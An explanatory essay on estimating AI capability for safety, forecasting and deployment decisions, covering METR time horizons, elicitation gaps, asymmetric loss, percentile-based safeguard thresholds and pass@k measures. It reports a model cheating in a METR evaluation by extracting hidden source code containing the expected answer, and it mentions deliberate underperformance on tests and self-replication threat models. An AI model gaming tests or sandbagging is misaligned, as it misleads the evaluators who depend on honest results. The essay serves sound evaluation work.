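# Upper-bound and unbiased estimates of AI capability: matching the estimate to the costs of error

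## What a capability estimate is, and which decisions it serves

A capability estimate is a number or range that describes how well an AI system can do a kind of task under stated conditions. AI developers, government institutes and independent testers produce these estimates by giving a model tasks and scoring its performance. People use the results to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, to predict what next year's models will be able to do, and to choose which work a firm can hand over to AI today. These uses differ in which errors do the most harm, so an estimate that suits one can be a poor guide for another.

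A test from November 2025 illustrates how far apart useful estimates can be. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, ran OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and sorted them by how long each takes a skilled person. The headline result was a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which means METR expected the model to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long.

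A forecaster fitting a trend can use this figure directly. It is slightly above the 2 hours 17 minutes of GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, and about where past growth would have put it. A manager deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised has little use for the task length at which it fails half the time. METR's 80% time horizon, about 30 minutes, is closer to what the manager needs. A safety reviewer wants to know how capable the system, or its near successors, might plausibly be. METR therefore projected OpenAI's progress six months ahead and took a figure near the top of the plausible range, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. That is about 27 times the manager's figure, but each suits the decision it serves. METR judged even the higher level too low for the catastrophes it was considering, such as a model that copies itself and survives outside human control.

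### From a task to a score

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* to express AI performance in human units. METR's page of updated results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes how METR measures it.

The testers start with self-contained tasks that a program can mark. In an example protocol from METR (2024), repairing a Linux server takes about half an hour, working out the rule inside a black-box function about two hours, and replicating a machine-learning paper about a day. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then connects the model to software that lets it act, tries it on a small practice set, and fixes trivial problems that make it fail. The model then gets six runs at each task in a separate, larger test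 set, roughly a thousand runs in all. Reviewers look for cheating and check that the model did not simply run out of computing budget. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve of success against task length, and the length at which the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon. The time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. When the model succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person.

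The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act, and it can greatly affect the model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games run by the ARC Prize foundation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% in a harness that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% in one that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. ARC Prize publishes both because the first harness allows a fair comparison between companies' models, while the second measures what a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

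Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show what it can do. It includes prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget as well as the harness. METR's guidelines (2024) list failures that good elicitation should remove: a bug cuts off the task instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. In such cases, a small fix can change the score a great deal without changing the model's underlying ability.

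A test can therefore draw out less capability than more or better elicitation would, and the difference is the elicitation gap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's model of that summer, scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness. It scored 38.3% when its past reasoning was retained and its long histories were condensed. The first test thus had a gap of at least 25 percentage points, and nobody knows how much remained after the second. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, though ARC Prize's own results for Astra point the same way. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, concludes that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it is a claim about only one test configuration.

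### Why a failure does not prove inability

One genuine success shows that a system can do a task under the conditions of the test, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may not have found the way to bring the ability out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. In the original test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a type of memory error that attackers use to break into programs. With a new harness from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several, so an upper bound of 5% would have been too low by a factor of twenty.

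Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything a model can do, and the model might underperform on purpose. This seems right if an upper bound means a proof. It is too strong if an upper bound means a number that the true capability exceeds only with some small stated probability, because failures are evidence of a model's limits, and some are much stronger evidence than others. A model that still reasons wrongly about a difficult concept after testers have tried hard to fix the problem gives better evidence of a limit than a model that fails after receiving only half its instructions. METR's guidelines rely on this distinction, though METR describes them as informed guesses that it had not confirmed by experiment.

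METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max included checks that make a model's failures more informative. METR tried other harnesses, but the model did worse with them. It also gave the model a very large computing budget, most of which brought only modest gains. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimated time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. An untried method might still work better, but these results make an undetected horizon of, say, 20 hours less plausible.

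Successes need checking too. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The 50% time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. A run in which the model steals the answer does not show that it can do the task, though it does show something a safety reviewer may well care about.

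Even a genuine success is evidence about the particular conditions of the test. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model which answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set. It could do worse or considerably better in real attacks, which are not drawn from a standard set.

### What a wrong number costs each reader

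| Reader | If the estimate is too high | If the estimate is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reviewer | Safeguards, delay or extra testing that the model did not need | A dangerous model in use without the safeguards it needed |
| Forecaster | A predicted date that is too early | A predicted date that is too late |
| Manager | Unchecked errors in finished work | People still doing work the system could have done |

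The reviewer usually worries about underestimating capability, because the resulting harm may be very large and irreversible. A developer cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) after publishing them. One possible standard in METR's 2024 protocol is that each developer impose less than a 1% risk of catastrophe over its whole lifetime of operation, which leaves little room for missing a danger. But false alarms can lead to expensive action against a risk that may not be there. The protocol tries to avoid being "overly conservative", and it suggests that the response to an early warning will often be to pause for better tests before anyone takes such action.

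How much harm an underestimate does also depends on who could use the capability. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, frames the reviewer's question as what a model enables a particular actor to accomplish. Advice on laboratory technique brings a novice with no materials only a little closer to a weapon but may remove the last obstacle for a well-equipped laboratory, even though the test score could be identical in both cases.

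For the manager, overestimating capability is usually the worse error. METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of time horizons, warns that a 50% horizon of a given number of hours does not mean that people can delegate all shorter tasks. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot. An average success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The average across these tasks would overstate GPT-5's usefulness to a firm whose work resembles the third it always failed.

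Real work is also messier than test tasks. METR observed that agents able to solve hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine, and it treats its benchmark figures as rough upper bounds on what models achieve in the world. This is somewhat reassuring for the reviewer but a warning for the manager, for whom an overestimate is the more harmful error.

For a forecaster, a date that is too early is about as bad as one that is too late, and a good deal of error in any single measurement is tolerable. METR says in its January note that the slope of the long-run trend mattered most, and that the exact horizon of any one model mattered less. If every horizon in the series were twice its true value, the slope would not change, and the predicted date for reaching a given level would be one doubling time too early, which is about seven months on the trend that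 Kwa and colleagues first reported. Errors that grow or shrink along the series matter more, because they change the slope. Most of METR's longer tasks lack human timings, so consistently misjudging their length could make recent progress look faster or slower than it was. Even perfect timings would leave another difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI systems than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

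People in all these roles call an estimate "conservative" when it errs towards the less harmful mistake, which means a higher number for the reviewer and a lower one for the manager. METR's 95% range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached up to 5 hours 50 minutes for the 50% horizon and down to 9 minutes for the 80% horizon, and a report could call either figure conservative. Usage varies even within safety work. METR's 2024 protocol gives a horizon of under one hour as a "very conservative" bound, below which METR thought serious risk unlikely. METR's later report describes its deliberately high projection of 13 hours 25 minutes as "aggressive". Both choices err towards safety, the first by setting a low threshold and the second by using a high estimate. A writer who uses the word "conservative" should say whether it raises or lowers the estimate.

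Whether it is worse for an estimate to be too high or too low depends on the decision, not the person's job title. A manager deciding how well to defend the firm against attackers who use the same model should, like the reviewer, worry about the estimate being too low.

### Upper bound, unbiased estimate, demonstrated lower bound

Suppose testers estimate that a new model, Model K, has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours, with the true value equally likely to be higher or lower. They think there is a 90% chance that the true value under test conditions is between 2 and 8 hours, a 5% chance that it is lower, and a 5% chance that it is higher. Model K completed well over half of its attempts at 2-hour tasks, and the testers found no cheating. The regulator has set a safety threshold of 6 hours, at which it requires stronger safeguards.

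Two hours is the demonstrated lower bound. The testers have runs that support it, and better elicitation could only raise it. The bound does not show how much more the model could do.

Four hours is an unbiased estimate in the median sense, meaning that over many such tests, errors would be too high as often as too low. "Unbiased" can also refer to the mean, meaning that the errors average out to zero. The two kinds of estimate differ when the uncertainty is lopsided, as it is for Model K, whose horizon could plausibly be 4 hours longer than the central figure but only 2 hours shorter.

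Eight hours is an upper-bound estimate because there is only a one-in-twenty chance that the true horizon is longer. A reviewer would require the safeguards if they compared 8 hours with the 6-hour threshold, but would ask for nothing if they compared 4 hours with it. How small the chance of exceeding the upper bound should be depends on the cost ratio, which is the cost of missing a real danger divided by the cost of a false alarm.

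The top of a published confidence range is not necessarily an upper bound on what a model can do. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, with a central estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes. METR calculated the range by repeatedly resampling its test data, so it reflects chance variation in the sample and widens when a suite has few tasks hard enough for the model. It does not account for harnesses that nobody tried. Model K's 8 hours has the same weakness, because it holds only under the conditions of the test. A reviewer who expects outsiders to find better methods needs to add a safety margin for what the test missed or for later improvement.

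The lowest of the three figures would not suit the manager either, because all three concern success half the time. Model K's horizon at 80% success is a stricter measure, and an unbiased estimate of it might be around one hour. A manager who also wanted to err on the low side would use the bottom of the range around that estimate, perhaps half an hour.

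## From the costs of error to the number to report

Choosing which number to report requires a probability for each possible value of the true capability and a loss function, which gives the cost of each possible error. The best number has the lowest expected cost, which is the average cost over all possible true values, weighted by their probabilities.

The testers of a second invented model, Model L, think that its 50% time horizon is around 3 hours. They describe their uncertainty with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the horizon follows a bell curve. This shape suits time horizons because errors in them tend to be multiplicative, with the true value as likely to be more than double the central figure as less than half of it. The bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.4 in natural logarithms, so there is about a two-in-three chance that the true horizon is between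 2 and 4.5 hours.

The median of this distribution is 3 hours and the mean is about 3.25 hours. The 90th percentile is 5.0 hours, meaning the true horizon has a 90% chance of falling below that value. The 95th percentile is 5.8 hours and the 99th is 7.6 hours. The regulator's safety threshold is still 6 hours. As with Model K, these figures leave out uncertainty from incomplete elicitation, which would raise the upper percentiles.

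### Which number has the lowest expected cost

Suppose first that cost grows with the square of the error, so that missing by two hours is four times as bad as missing by one. If Y is the unknown true horizon and x is the number reported, the expected cost is the average of (x − Y)². Its slope as x changes is 2(x − mean of Y), so the expected cost is lowest when x is the mean. The testers should therefore report the mean, 3.25 hours. If cost instead grows in proportion to the size of the error, they should report the median, 3 hours. The mean is higher because the distribution has a long upper tail, and squaring gives the large errors in that tail more weight.

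In both cases an overestimate costs the same as an underestimate of equal size. Now let each hour of underestimate cost cᵤ and each hour of overestimate cost cₒ. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, derive the best estimate for these costs, and the argument is short. Write F(x) for the probability that the true horizon is at or below x, and imagine raising the reported number by a tiny amount d:

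- With probability 1 − F(x) the true horizon is higher than x. The underestimate shrinks, which saves cᵤ × d.
- With probability F(x) the true horizon is lower. The overestimate grows, which costs cₒ × d.

Raising the number is worthwhile as long as cᵤ(1 − F(x)) is greater than cₒF(x). The two sides balance when

F(x) = cᵤ/(cᵤ + cₒ).

The best estimate is therefore a quantile, which is a percentile written as a fraction. If an hour of underestimate costs nine times as much as an hour of overestimate, the fraction is 9/10 and the testers should report the 90th percentile. If the costs are equal, the fraction is 1/2, which gives the median again. The derivation doesn't assume a bell curve, so the rule holds for a distribution of any shape.

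The table gives the expected cost of four possible reports on Model L, in units where one hour of overestimate costs 1.

| Number reported | Equal costs | Underestimates 9 times as costly | Underestimates 99 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 hours (median) | 1.01 | 6.05 | 62.8 |
| 3.25 hours (mean) | 1.03 | 5.15 | 51.5 |
| 5.0 hours (90th percentile) | 1.99 | 2.89 | 13.1 |
| 7.6 hours (99th percentile) | 4.38 | 4.48 | 5.5 |

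Choosing between the mean and the median hardly matters here, but choosing a percentile that suits the wrong balance of errors can greatly increase the expected loss. When underestimates are 99 times as bad as overestimates, the median's expected loss is over eleven times that of the 99th percentile. When the two errors are equally bad, the 99th percentile's expected loss is over four times that of the median. For a manager who loses nine times as much from an overestimate as from an underestimate, the fraction is 1/10, so the best figure is the 10th percentile of whichever horizon matters to the firm, which is 1.8 hours for Model L's 50% horizon.

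Whether two errors have equal costs also depends on the units. If the true horizon is 4 hours, estimates of 2 and 8 hours are both wrong by a factor of two, but the first is off by 2 hours and the second by 4. Pearse, Cressie and Gunawan (2024), in *Optimal prediction of positive-valued spatial processes*, point out that absolute error and squared error, which most people regard as symmetric, are asymmetric for multiplicative errors like these. Here the penalty for the overestimate is twice as large under absolute error and four times as large under squared error. Someone who thinks doubling and halving are equally bad should measure errors on a logarithmic scale.

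Costs may also grow faster than in proportion to the error. If a model is slightly more capable than reported, existing safeguards might still cope, but a model several times more capable might defeat them altogether. The economist Hal Varian introduced a loss function for lopsided costs of this kind in 1975, in a paper on valuing property. It is known as LINEX because cost rises almost linearly for errors in one direction and almost exponentially for errors in the other. If e is the true value minus the estimate, the cost is

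b(exp(ae) − ae − 1).

The constant b sets the scale, and a positive value of a penalizes underestimates more than overestimates of the same size. The estimate with the lowest expected cost is (1/a) × log(mean of exp(aY)). When Y follows a bell curve, this equals the mean plus a/2 times the variance. In *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, Zellner (1986) credits this result to Varian.

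Model L's bell curve describes the logarithm of the horizon, so e has to be a difference in logarithms. If e were in hours, every estimate would have an infinite expected cost, because the exponential cost grows faster than the log-normal tail shrinks. With a = 5, underestimating by a factor of two costs about 11 times as much as overestimating by a factor of two, and for a factor of four it costs about 170 times as much. The best estimate is then 4.5 hours.

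Uncertainty raises a LINEX estimate more steeply than it raises a percentile. If the standard deviation doubled to 0.8, Model L's 90th percentile would go from 5.0 to 8.4 hours, but the LINEX estimate would go from 4.5 to 14.9. In practice, *a* is hard to choose because few people have a feel for it. Cressie (2022), in *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment*, suggests picking the value that reproduces a familiar percentile. For Model L, setting *a* to about 8.2 reproduces the 95th percentile, but someone still has to choose the percentile.

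### When the decision is yes or no

The regulator uses the number to decide whether to require stronger safeguards, and it can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm means requiring them for a model below the threshold, and a miss means not requiring them for a model above it. Let a false alarm cost 1 unit and a miss cost R units, so that R is the cost ratio, and let p be the probability that the model is above the threshold.

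Requiring safeguards has an expected cost of 1 − p, because it is a mistake only if the model is below the threshold. Not requiring them has an expected cost of pR. The regulator should therefore require safeguards when pR is greater than 1 − p, which is the same as

p > 1/(1 + R).

Doctors use this rule to decide when a test result justifies an invasive procedure. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He implicitly treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since 1/(1 + 4) is 20%.

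Model L has about a 4% chance of exceeding 6 hours. A regulator should therefore require the safeguards if a miss is more than about 23 times as bad as a false alarm, because 1/(1 + 23) is also about 4%. A regulator who thinks a miss is 10 times as bad should let the model go ahead without them, and one who thinks it is 50 times as bad should require them. Model K, with a median of 4 hours and a 90% range of 2 to 8, has about a 17% chance of exceeding 6 hours if its distribution is log-normal too, which lowers the threshold to about 5 times as bad.

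The regulator can reach the same decision by comparing a percentile with the threshold. The chance of exceeding 6 hours is more than 1/(1 + R) exactly when the chance of being at or below 6 hours is less than R/(1 + R), which means the R/(1 + R) quantile is above 6 hours. With R = 19, for example, the regulator should look at the 95th percentile. For Model L this is 5.8 hours, just under the threshold, and the model's chance of exceeding 6 hours is 4%, just under the required 5%. With R = 99, the 99th percentile is 7.6 hours, so the regulator should require safeguards.

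A "95% upper bound" is the right figure to compare with a threshold if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Using the median instead treats the two errors as equally bad, and Cressie makes the same point about any rule that acts when the probability passes 50%. Using Model L's mean treats a miss as only about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) proves in general form that the link between the quantile and the probability holds for every threshold. Testers who report Model L's 95th percentile can therefore serve both a regulator with a 6-hour threshold and a developer with a 5-hour threshold, if both have a cost ratio of 19. The regulator would let the model pass, and the developer would add safeguards. If their cost ratios differed, they would need different percentiles.

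The rule treats every miss as equally harmful, whether the model is barely over the threshold or far beyond it. Two models could each have a 4% chance of exceeding 6 hours, one probably by an hour and the other by twenty, and the rule would give the same decision for both. This is reasonable if the threshold marks a real change in what the model can do, such as becoming able to finish an attack unaided. If harm keeps rising with capability, the regulator should average the harm over all the possible horizons above the threshold and compare that with the cost of safeguards.

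### Judging an estimate afterwards

Suppose two testers agree completely about Model L, but one reports a horizon of 3 hours and the other reports 5.8. A much larger test later puts the horizon at 3.5 hours. The first tester was closer but did not necessarily do the better job, because the second may have been asked for an upper bound.

Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows how badly a comparison of forecasters can go wrong when their task isn't specified. He simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and had three imaginary forecasters predict each day's value with a single number. A statistician who knew how the simulation worked predicted the true mean for each day. An optimist predicted 5 every day, and a pessimist predicted 0.05.

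The statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had a lower average absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist had the lowest error relative to the size of the forecast. The statistician was the most skilled of the three, but the prices were so skewed that their median was less than half their mean, and a forecaster who reports means will do poorly on a measure that rewards medians. When Gneiting let the statistician adapt each forecast to the measure in use, the average absolute error fell to 0.86 and the relative error to 0.75, and nobody did better on any measure.

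Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a single number must either tell the forecaster in advance how they will score it or name the quantity they want, such as the mean or the 95th percentile. If they name a quantity, they must use a score that is "consistent" with it, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting that quantity honestly. Squared error is consistent with the mean and absolute error with the median. A request for a "best estimate" of a model's time horizon specifies neither a score nor a quantity, so testers with identical evidence can give different answers in good faith.

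For a percentile, the standard choice is the quantile score, which uses the same lopsided linear costs as the derivation above. For a 95th percentile, the penalty is 0.95 for each hour by which the true value exceeds the estimate and 0.05 for each hour by which it falls short. If Model L's true horizon is 3.5 hours, the tester who reported 5.8 gets a penalty of 0.115 and the one who reported 3 gets 0.475, which reverses their ranking. A single case is weak evidence about a tester's skill, so these scores are useful only when averaged over many estimates.

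Many different scores are consistent with the same percentile, and the choice among them can still affect which of two imperfect testers ranks higher. Ehm and colleagues show that every such score is a weighted mixture of simple scores, each based on the false alarms and misses at a single threshold. Their Murphy diagram plots each tester's average penalty at every possible threshold. If one tester has the lower penalty at all thresholds, that tester is better on every consistent score. If the curves cross, the better tester depends on where the thresholds are.

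A regulator worried about how far a model might exceed the threshold could ask for the average of the worst 5% of cases, which is about 6.9 hours for Model L. Banks call this measure conditional value-at-risk. Gneiting proves that no score is consistent with it, meaning that no score can be relied on to reward honest reports of it, so a regulator who asked for this number alone could not compare testers' answers fairly. Percentiles do not have this problem, which is a practical reason to prefer them in a reporting rule.

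Testers could also report the whole distribution and let each reader take the figure that suits their costs of error. This is usually the most helpful option, and Gneiting regards full distributions as the ideal. But the choice of score for judging those distributions still matters. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) studied scores whose expected penalty is lowest for the true distribution. Real forecasts are never exactly right, and these scores penalise different mistakes more heavily. For bell curves, the logarithmic score favours a distribution that is too wide over one that is equally too narrow, while the continuous ranked probability score, also popular, does the opposite. In a comparison of real Covid-19 forecasts, one team ranked sixth on the logarithmic score and second on the other. For a safety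 decision, an overconfident distribution is usually the more dangerous mistake because its upper percentiles are too low, so the logarithmic score is the safer of these two for choosing among testers.

### Mean-unbiased, median-unbiased and calibrated

Suppose testers encounter many models, know exactly as much about each as they do about Model L, and have an accurate distribution. If they report 3 hours each time, the estimate is median-unbiased but 0.25 hours too low on average. If they report 3.25 hours, it is mean-unbiased but too high about 58% of the time.

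If the testers report 5.8 hours as a 95th percentile, their estimate will be too high 95% of the time, and by about 2.5 hours on average. It is heavily biased in both senses, but it is calibrated, because the true value falls below the bound as often as the testers said it would. Calibration alone doesn't make an estimate useful. Testers who ignored their results and gave the same very wide range for every model might be calibrated over the years, but they couldn't tell a regulator which models to worry about.

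A change of scale can turn one kind of unbiased estimate into another. Analysts often work with the logarithm of the time horizon, because growth at a steady rate then appears as a straight line. Taking logarithms keeps values in the same order, so the 90th percentile of Model L's log horizon converts back to the 90th percentile in hours, 5.0. But its mean log horizon, the logarithm of 3, converts back to 3 hours, while its mean horizon is 3.25 hours. An analyst who averages in logarithms and then converts to hours therefore gets a median-unbiased estimate, about 8% below the mean. The shortfall would be 27% if the standard deviation of the log horizon were 0.8. Analysts need the mean in hours to add up or average hours across models, but they can use a percentile on either scale to compare a model with a threshold.

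Whether a method is unbiased also depends on which repetitions its errors are averaged over. In the classical sense, an unbiased method gives the right answer on average when testers apply it repeatedly to the same model. Careful testers may reasonably depart from this when a noisy test gives a surprisingly high result, by pulling their estimate some way towards what similar models have achieved. For a model that really is exceptional, such estimates will be too low on average. But Zellner points out that they can have smaller squared errors than unbiased ones, because average squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, and accepting a little bias can reduce the variance by more than it adds in squared bias.

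Zellner mainly disagreed with economists who took biased forecasts as a sign that the forecasters were irrational. Someone who minimises a LINEX loss deliberately biases their forecasts in one direction, and biases them more when the evidence is weaker. A track record of overestimates can therefore come from either sensible caution or error, and the record alone is not enough to tell which.

### If nobody can price a catastrophe

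A natural objection is that the harm from a catastrophe can't be measured against ordinary losses. If an AI system might help someone kill thousands of people, measuring those deaths in the same units as a delayed product launch seems to treat a moral question with false precision.

Medicine has the same problem. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast radiotherapy, notes that the benefit of a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. But the yes-or-no rule requires only the ratio of how bad a miss is to how bad a false alarm is, and a very rough idea of this ratio is usually enough. A reviewer who thinks a miss is between 50 and a million times as bad as a false alarm should require safeguards for Model L, while one who thinks it is between 2 and 20 times as bad should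 not. Only a reviewer whose range includes 23 has to think harder about the ratio.

The next table shows where the decision changes for models with other medians, keeping the 6-hour threshold and the standard deviation of 0.4.

| Median time horizon | Chance of exceeding 6 hours | Cost ratio at which the decision flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 in 270,000 | 270,000 |
| 2 hours | 0.3% | 330 |
| 3 hours | 4% | 23 |
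| 4 hours | 16% | 5 |
| 5 hours | 32% | 2 |
| 6 hours | 50% | 1 |

For a model with a median of 5 hours, anyone who thinks a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm should require safeguards, and few people who worry about catastrophes would put the ratio lower than that. Disagreement about how bad each error is matters much more for models with medians of 2 or 3 hours, where reasonable people could disagree about whether to require safeguards.

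The figure for the 1-hour model deserves little trust. It depends on the far tail of the bell curve, and no realistic number of test tasks could confirm the shape of that tail. If there is at least a 1-in-1,000 chance that something went wrong with the test and the model is over the threshold, the ratio at which safeguards become required is at most 999. A reviewer with a ratio of 10,000 would then require safeguards for the 1-hour model too, and could change that decision only by improving the test.

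Even for Model L, a modest increase in the spread greatly lowers the ratio at which the decision flips, from about 95 with a standard deviation of 0.3 to about 11 with 0.5. The testers' estimate of their own uncertainty can therefore matter as much as the regulator's view of the costs.

When the ratio is near the point where the decision changes, breaking it into parts can help. Suppose that safeguards for Model L would cost $10 million, mostly through delay, and that if the model is over the threshold and has no safeguards, there is a 1-in-20 chance of a disaster costing $10 billion. If safeguards would halve this chance, they would prevent $250 million of expected harm, or $240 million after their own cost. The ratio is 240 to 10, or 24, which is just enough to justify them. If the safeguards cost $20 million instead, the ratio would be 11.5 and they would not be worthwhile. But if the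 disaster would cost $1 trillion, they would be justified unless they cost more than $1 billion.

This calculation should include how effective the safeguards are as well as how large the disaster would be, because a miss matters little if the safeguards would have done nothing. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* makes a similar point about medicine: the better a treatment works, the lower the risk at which it is worth giving.

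People sometimes infer the cost ratio from existing behaviour. Cressie quotes the head of Australia's insurance industry body as saying that only 3% of the money spent on disasters such as floods goes on prevention and planning, and 97% on cleaning up. He suggests that officials deciding whether to evacuate might therefore predict a river's peak height with the 97th percentile, which implies a cost ratio of about 32. For Model L the 97th percentile is 6.4 hours, enough to trigger safeguards. The split in spending is a weak basis for the ratio, because it doesn't compare the costs of the two errors. A country that neglected flood prevention would spend more on cleaning up, but its neglect would not make underestimates any worse.

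A better response to disagreement is to state the decision for a range of ratios. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* does this for a program that flags possible tumours. It gives results for action thresholds from 5% to 30%, which correspond to treating a missed cancer as between 19 and 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The paper uses a range because a single threshold would hide how much the result depends on this preference. For Model L, the statement would be that safeguards are worthwhile if a miss is more than about 23 times as bad as a false alarm.

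An infinite ratio would make any probability above zero enough to require safeguards, so the regulator would have to require them for every model, however weak, and testing would make no difference. This is a problem for people who would reject any finite ratio when human extinction is possible. Cressie makes much the same objection to minimising the worst possible loss, because that method ignores how likely each outcome is.

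The choice is harder when a false alarm could also be catastrophic. For instance, a delay might leave hospitals and power grids without a defensive tool while attackers obtain an equivalent elsewhere. Both costs are then enormous and uncertain, and people may disagree about whether their ratio is 1,000 or less than 1. No calculation can resolve that disagreement, but for Model L the two sides only need to agree on whether the ratio is above or below 23.

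## Choosing what counts as a success

A regulator can tell from a percentile how cautious an estimate is, but not what quantity is being estimated. Before testers can estimate how likely Model L is to exceed the 6-hour threshold, they have to decide which runs count as successes. They must decide, for example, whether the model gets one attempt at each task or twenty, and whether a right answer counts if the model reached it by a forbidden route. These choices are part of the estimand, the exact quantity an estimate is meant to match, and can change the estimate far more than the choice between a median and a 95th percentile.

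Testers can settle most of them before seeing any scores, by asking four questions about the decision that the number will serve:

1. Who would use the system, and with what tools, skill and money?
2. How many attempts would they get?
3. Could they spot a failed attempt and discard it at little cost?
4. Which of the shortcuts available in the test would also work for them?

The same test runs should produce different capability estimates for different users. Someone breaking into a company's network can try many times, usually knows when an attempt has worked, and follows no rules. A firm that lets a model issue refunds unsupervised gets one attempt per customer and may learn of a mistake weeks later.

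### Success once, on average or every time

Testers who run a model several times on each task can report three measures. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. The table compares two models that both have a pass@1 of 30%.

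| Measure | 30% chance on every task | 30% of tasks always solved, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 30% | 30% |
| pass@10 | 97% | 30% |
| pass^3 | 3% | 30% |

Extra attempts make the first model far more dangerous when an attacker uses it, but they don't make the second any more dangerous. Testers need to run each task repeatedly because an average success rate doesn't show this difference.

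Real models fall between these extremes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran a range of models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3, a model with public weights, solved 94% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was 18%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass@1, at 58%, and second on pass^20, at 47%. If it had a 58% chance on every task, its pass^20 would be about 1 in 50,000, so most of its successes must come from tasks it solves nearly every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, found one category in which Astra's pass@3 and pass^3 were equal, meaning it solved each task either every time or never.

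Pass@k suits a user who can recognise a success, such as a programmer who generates ten versions of a function and keeps the one that passes the tests. Extra attempts are much less useful to someone who cannot. A novice with ten sets of laboratory instructions, only one of them correct, may be unable to tell which one it is, and picking at random brings the chance of success back to pass@1.

For agents that work without a human checking them, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends pass^k. Its example is an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time, which has a 97% chance of at least one success in three requests but only a 34% chance of handling all three. Pass^k is the right measure if one failure ruins the whole job, as in a process with three dependent steps. But if each failed booking costs the airline the same amount, the total cost depends only on the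 average failure rate, and pass@1 is enough.

The number of attempts an evaluation allows should reflect what each one costs. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes a simulated company network that the UK government's AI Security Institute spent five months building. In results from December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 each. Ten attempts would cost less than $2,000, so money would hardly limit a serious attacker. The length of each attempt also matters, and *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) treats it as a separate budget because ten short attempts may achieve less than one long one.

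Calculating these measures from a limited number of runs requires some care. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 6 runs at a task. Putting the observed rate of 1/3 into the formula gives a pass@3 of 70%. The unbiased method instead looks at all 20 ways of choosing three of the six runs. Sixteen of them include a success, so the estimate is 80%. With c successes in n runs, it is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

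where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The matching estimate for pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k). Using the observed rate makes pass@k too low on average and pass^k too high. *One Success Isn't Reliability* used it for pass^20, so its figures for consistent success are probably somewhat generous.

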